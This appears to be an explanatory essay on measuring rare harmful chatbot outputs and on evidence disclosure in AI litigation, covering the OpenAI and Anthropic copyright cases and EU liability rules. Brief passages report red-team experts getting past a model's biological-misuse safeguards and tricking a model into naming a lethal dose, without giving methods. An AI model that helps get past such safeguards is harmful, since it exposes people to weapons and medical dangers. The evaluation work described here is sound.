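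The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this before adding Grok's features. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry in February. In May, EU legislators agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems released without reasonable safeguards against making such images.

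The main legal issue in these investigations is what X did about the risk, and a few examples were enough to show that something had gone wrong. None of the investigations depends on whether the number of images of children was 19,000 or 28,000. The estimate is more useful for judging how serious the failure was, which can affect a fine.

Sampling could also show whether the restrictions worked. If a new random sample of 20,000 images contained no sexualised images of children, the rate would very probably be below 0.015%, a fall of at least 97%. Even so, at just under that rate, 4.6 million images could include nearly 700 of them. For content this serious, a regulator would still want to know what the company was doing about any that remained.

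### Does worst-case testing punish capable models?

Developers can object that tests under the AI Act's Code measure what a model could do at its worst, and so make better models look more dangerous. For example, one model might answer half of all requests for help with a weapon but give instructions that don't work, while another answers only one in 1,000 but gives instructions that do. The second model will look more dangerous in a test for working instructions, even though it refuses far more often.

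The test seems right for this kind of harm. Useless instructions are not much of a threat however often a model gives them, but a user who can try the second model 1,000 times will probably get working instructions at least once. The second model's greater ability is part of the danger, so counting it doesn't penalize the model for an unrelated skill.

The objection is more convincing when a regulator compares companies by the number of failures they report. Suppose two companies have identical models that fail once in 100,000 prompts. One tests its model on 1,000 prompts and has a 99% chance of finding no failures. The other tests a million prompts and finds about ten. If the regulator punished the second company, other companies would have a reason to test less.

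Comparing models after the same amount of effort would avoid this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The experts eventually got past both models' safeguards, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden a large improvement.

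A capable model may also do more good, since knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen could also help a vaccine researcher. A company can use a bad test result to decide who should get which version, without necessarily keeping the model off the market, much as Anthropic offers Fable to everyone but Mythos only to approved organisations.

Worst-case tests are less suitable for harms that people don't seek out. A more capable model will probably make fewer mistakes about medicines. If an expert can trick it into naming a lethal dose, that is weak evidence of danger to patients. A regulator concerned about patients should test the model on questions patients ask, including badly worded ones. Similarly, GM had to allow for owners who overloaded their trucks somewhat, but not for someone trying to break the wheels.

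## Who must disclose the logs and the failed attempts?

A regulator can demand a company's records, but a person who sues the company has to persuade a judge to order their disclosure. Those records matter more than usual when the harmful output is rare, because a single output proves little until the court knows how many other outputs there were. Usually only one side knows that, since the developer has the logs of what its chatbot told everyone else, and an investigator who got a harmful answer knows how many prompts failed first.

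In American lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. To limit what they hand over, developers tend to rely on the rule that the burden must be proportional to the needs of the case, and investigators on the rule that lawyers can usually keep their own preparations private.

### Why the publishers wanted the irrelevant chats

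According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the *Times* demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations in May 2025. In July, the news publishers asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

In October, OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' works. The publishers went back to court the next day, and on 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The publishers had already dismissed the company's concern for its users' privacy as "simply a pretext" in a letter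 to the judge (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

OpenAI's 99.99% may well be right, but the conversations it called irrelevant made up nearly all of the denominator when its expert later reported 24 matches in 20 million conversations. The percentage also allows a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduced some of the publishers' text in conversations that involved their works. If fewer than 0.01% of the 20 million conversations involved those works, that is fewer than 2,000. If all 24 matches were among them, the rate was at least 1.2%. The estimate depends on what OpenAI counted as related to the lawsuit.

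On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders, which he found "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He found that users were adequately protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the data. Stein distinguished the secret wiretap case OpenAI had relied on, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. He also held that conversations without any copying could still be relevant, since they might support OpenAI's fair use defence, and that no authority required a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

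National Law Review notes that a company that offers to run the search and hand over the results can also control how the search works. In *Concord*, the search rule could determine whether a conversation was included. The music publishers wanted every record that contained both "lyrics" and the title of one of their songs, while Anthropic wanted only records in which the two were within five words of each other. The judge settled on 20 words in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025).

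OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations on 15 December 2025, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in them. Wang called the data "unusable" and put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which works out to over 1,200 redactions per log. A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which dated from before OpenAI had a filter against regurgitation. The publishers say OpenAI had collected these logs for its own tests and already had 78 million of them by June 2023, with personal details removed. In May 2026, OpenAI replied that this larger set had been open to the publishers' inspection since April 2025. If so, the two sides spent months disputing data the publishers could already have searched. The publishers answer that OpenAI had either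 buried the set among its training files or hadn't realised it was there.

### Would the deleted chats have changed the rate?

The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026. In their motion, News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI repeatedly told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles, although it already had tools that could. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued in December 2023, and kept deleting them after 13 May 2025, when Wang ordered it to preserve them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the lead lawyer for the *Times*, Ian Crosby, as saying that OpenAI "lied" to the court.

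Some of the deleted conversations belonged to the sample. According to the motion, OpenAI replaced over a million of these and another 731,402 that it lost to a processing error. Together, these make up nearly 9% of the sample, although the motion gives the figure as 10% and elsewhere refers to more than 2 million logs.

Deletion biases a rate only if the deleted conversations differ from the ones that remain. Wang had identified this assumption a year earlier, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). OpenAI's argument that the deletions didn't matter implied that there was no material difference between the two groups. If a share *d* of all conversations is gone, and matches were *k* times as common among those as among the rest, then

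true rate = rate in the surviving logs × [1 + *d*(*k* − 1)]

If 20% of conversations were deleted and matches were five times as common in them as in the remaining ones, the true rate would be 1.8 times the measured one, or about 2.2 per million instead of 1.2. For the true rate to reach one in 10,000, matches would have to be more than 400 times as common in the deleted conversations. The public version of the motion blacks out the share that OpenAI reported deleting.

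OpenAI could have measured *k*. According to the motion, it keeps logs searchable for about 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. Wang ordered it to search some of those logs to test whether the deletions mattered, but the public version blacks out that result as well. Such a test needn't be huge, because if matches were five times as common in conversations awaiting deletion, a search of 1 million of these should find about six matches instead of about one.

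The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also want a formal finding that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles fetched from the web. OpenAI could not dispute that finding, and the jury would have to accept it. The publishers could still use the sample to show how ChatGPT works. There is some logic to this seemingly one-sided request, because a biased sample can still prove that something happened, even if it can't reliably show how often.

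OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion in August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the motion is based on routine discovery practices and mischaracterises events. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

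A finding of systematic regurgitation would be hard to reconcile with the low rates that even the publishers' own experts found. The case for a finding about articles fetched from the web is stronger, because the publishers say the replacements specifically removed conversations that used such articles.

### How hidden failures inflate a rate

An investigator can distort the rate of harmful answers more easily than a developer can. Suppose an investigator sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts and gets ten harmful answers.

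| What the investigator discloses | Harmful answers | Failures | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| The ten successes and 40 of the failures | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Only the successes | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The second row is the most misleading because it looks like a complete experiment, whereas a court that saw only the ten successes would at least suspect other attempts.

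Even a complete record of one session can mislead. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and an investigator runs 100 sessions of 20 attempts each. There is an 82% chance that at least one session will contain two or more harmful answers. The investigator could disclose every prompt from that session and truthfully report a rate of at least 10%, ten times the real one. The other side therefore needs to know how many sessions there were.

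### Can lawyers keep their failed prompts private?

American courts protect lawyers' preparations for a lawsuit, known as work product, and give the strongest protection to material that reveals the lawyers' thinking. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case in California, book authors attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint. OpenAI wanted all the authors' tests, including the failed ones. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand them over, but in August 2024 District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín disagreed, because the authors' lawyers had written the prompts, which revealed their ideas about how to question ChatGPT. She ruled that using some results in the complaint removed protection only from the prompts and account settings behind those results.

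That ruling protects the lawyers' strategy, but it leaves the court without the total number of attempts, which it needs to calculate how often the harmful output occurs. As a compromise, the lawyers could disclose the number of attempts, the number of different prompts, the model versions and the settings, while keeping the wording of the failed prompts private. A count such as 990 would probably reveal little about their strategy.

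The protection also depends on who did the testing. An expert who testifies in a federal court must disclose the facts and data considered in forming an opinion, which would normally include failed runs. A consultant who only helps the lawyers rarely has to disclose anything. Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had asked for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, the *Times*'s 100 examples of copied articles, and had asked to question the consultant who worked on it. The difference in disclosure rules may explain both requests. The *Times* presented the exhibit as evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, so it seems fair that someone should have to explain under oath how many attempts it took to produce the examples.

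The developer's own logs may also contain the failed attempts, because the investigator was using its service. In *Concord*, the publishers argued that they needed to tell their own prompts apart from those of ordinary users and Anthropic's staff. The judge ordered Anthropic to disclose the usernames and email addresses of its employees and agents, and of any publishers' accounts it knew about. Anthropic could replace other users' details with codes, provided that each user's prompts stayed linked and it kept a key. With this information, either side can remove the test prompts before estimating how often ordinary users ask for lyrics, and can count how many times the investigators tried.

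The order covers only accounts that Anthropic knew about, so an investigator who used a private email address could escape notice. Disclosure also depends on the logs being kept. According to the *Times* motion, OpenAI searched the logs of its API, the connection through which other software uses its models, for the Exhibit J examples soon after the lawsuit began, and later destroyed virtually all of those logs. If the consultant used the API, the best independent record of the failed attempts may have been lost.

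### What should happen when a party won't disclose?

The *Concord* judge dealt with the problem in advance. Her March 2025 order required Anthropic to produce a sample of prompts and outputs from before and after the lawsuit began, and barred it from later denying that the sample represented the six months of records. The publishers could still dispute that the sample was representative if it favoured Anthropic. Because Anthropic held the records and couldn't disown an unfavourable result, it had good reason to draw the sample properly. The order didn't exclude any evidence from the case.

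The New York publishers, by contrast, are asking the court to stop a developer from using a sample it produced. That may be a suitable punishment for serious misconduct, but the court would lose a rate based on 20 million real conversations. A milder remedy would let OpenAI cite its 24 matches only together with the share of conversations it deleted and the result of the 30-day test. The jury could then judge how far the deletions might have changed the rate.

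A court can go further and give an adverse inference instruction, which tells the jury that it may, or must, assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can do this for lost electronic records only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the party was merely careless, the court can do no more than is necessary to cure the harm. The publishers say that OpenAI's false statements about its search tools prove intent. A company that deletes chats because its users pressed "delete" has a more innocent explanation, but a weaker one once a judge has ordered the company to stop deleting them.

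An adverse inference also has to be about something specific. For the woman with the lost chat, a jury could infer that the missing log contained the dangerous dose, which would decide the main issue. It is much less clear what a jury should infer about a rate, because "higher than 1.2 per million" could mean 1.3 or 1,000.

It would be better for the two sides to agree on the test beforehand. They could fix the model version, settings, prompts, number of runs and definition of a harmful answer, then exchange every result. Getty and Stability did part of this when they agreed on a sample of 10,000 user prompts, and Getty's later complaint that the sample was too small failed. English patent courts have a stricter procedure. A party that wants to rely on an experiment must give notice with full details, and the other side can ask to see it repeated. In *Mayne Pharma v. Debiopharm* (2006), the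 court held that a party relying on an experiment had given up its right to withhold the trial runs that led up to it. Those trial runs closely resemble an investigator's failed prompts. The main weakness of agreed tests is that the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone sues.

If an investigator refuses to say how many attempts there were, a court could still accept the output as proof that the model can produce it. The court could disregard any claim about how often the model does so, since only that claim depends on the missing number.

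### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Most European legal systems have nothing like American discovery, but Article 9 of the new EU Product Liability Directive lets a claimant ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider confidential information and trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if a developer handed over 20 million unsorted conversations.

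Article 9 lets either side request evidence from the other. A company that shows it needs the claimant's evidence to defend itself can ask for it, so it could request the prompts that failed to produce the harmful output. National rules on lawyers' confidential work may still protect some of those prompts.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds several presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

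Another presumption applies if a claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. This rule seems written for AI, since the Directive's preamble mentions machine learning and the difficulty of explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Having to show only that something is likely makes the claimant's task much easier in countries where judges normally have to be firmly convinced of a fact. It makes less difference in Ireland, where the usual civil standard is already "more likely than not".

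The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A developer might do so with complete logs or a properly run test, so it has a reason to keep its logs and test records.

But the woman with the lost chat could still have trouble. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that erased the log under a routine 30-day policy may not have failed to disclose anything. A missing log is also a different problem from technical complexity, although the words "in particular" leave room for other difficulties. She could ask for the company's test results and its logs of other users' conversations, which might prove a defect, but she would still need some evidence that the defect affected her. The courts haven't yet had to decide these questions.

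### The "privatization of proof"

Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that disputes like these shift power from courts to companies. A claimant has to show why the evidence is necessary before a judge will order its disclosure, but often can't show that without first seeing the evidence. Many claims therefore end before anyone examines their merits. "Privatization of proof" refers to this control of decisive evidence by private parties.

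The best examples come from criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures. In 2015, a California appeals court refused to let a defendant's expert examine its source code, partly because published studies already supported the program. In 2021, a New Jersey court allowed access and noted that the program's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The New Jersey defendant got access partly because someone else had already audited a similar program and found a hidden choice to leave out some of the data.

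AI companies are in a similar position when the only published figures on harmful answers come from their own tests. An outsider can prompt the model but can't see the logs, the older versions or the filters. Cen and colleagues add that access may be useless without experts, computing power and somewhere to run the analysis. This applies more to an injured user with one lawyer than to the *Times*, which got more than 100 million conversations after two years of motions.

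The companies' objections have some force, though, and privacy is the most serious. The 20 million conversations belong to people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit, and someone who mentions a rare illness and a small town may be identifiable even without a name. Preserving chats that users chose to delete is arguably worse, because it breaks a promise to them. Cost is another objection. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, and a small developer facing such a bill might settle a weak claim to avoid paying it. Trade secrets deserve protection when disclosure would help a competitor or show people how to get round a safety filter, but they are a poor reason to withhold a simple count of harmful answers.

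Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. In a dispute over a rate, the claimant's expert could supply a search program, and the developer could run it on all its logs and return only the counts and the matching conversations. The search would cover far more than a sample, and nobody would have to read millions of private chats. It would also avoid a weakness in OpenAI's October 2025 offer, which would have let the company control the search. Spot checks couldn't have fixed that weakness, because even if the publishers had read 10,000 of the rejected conversations and found no matches, the rate of missed matches could still have been 300 per million, 250 times the rate OpenAI reported.

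This is difficult because the claimant would be working on the opponent's computers. The publishers tried it with OpenAI's training data, which they could inspect only on machines that the company controlled. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and later the loss of their search results. OpenAI says that the publishers had asked for the change that caused the loss, that the change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the publishers could have run the searches again. A neutral expert could run the machines instead. Federal judges can appoint one under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but they seldom do.
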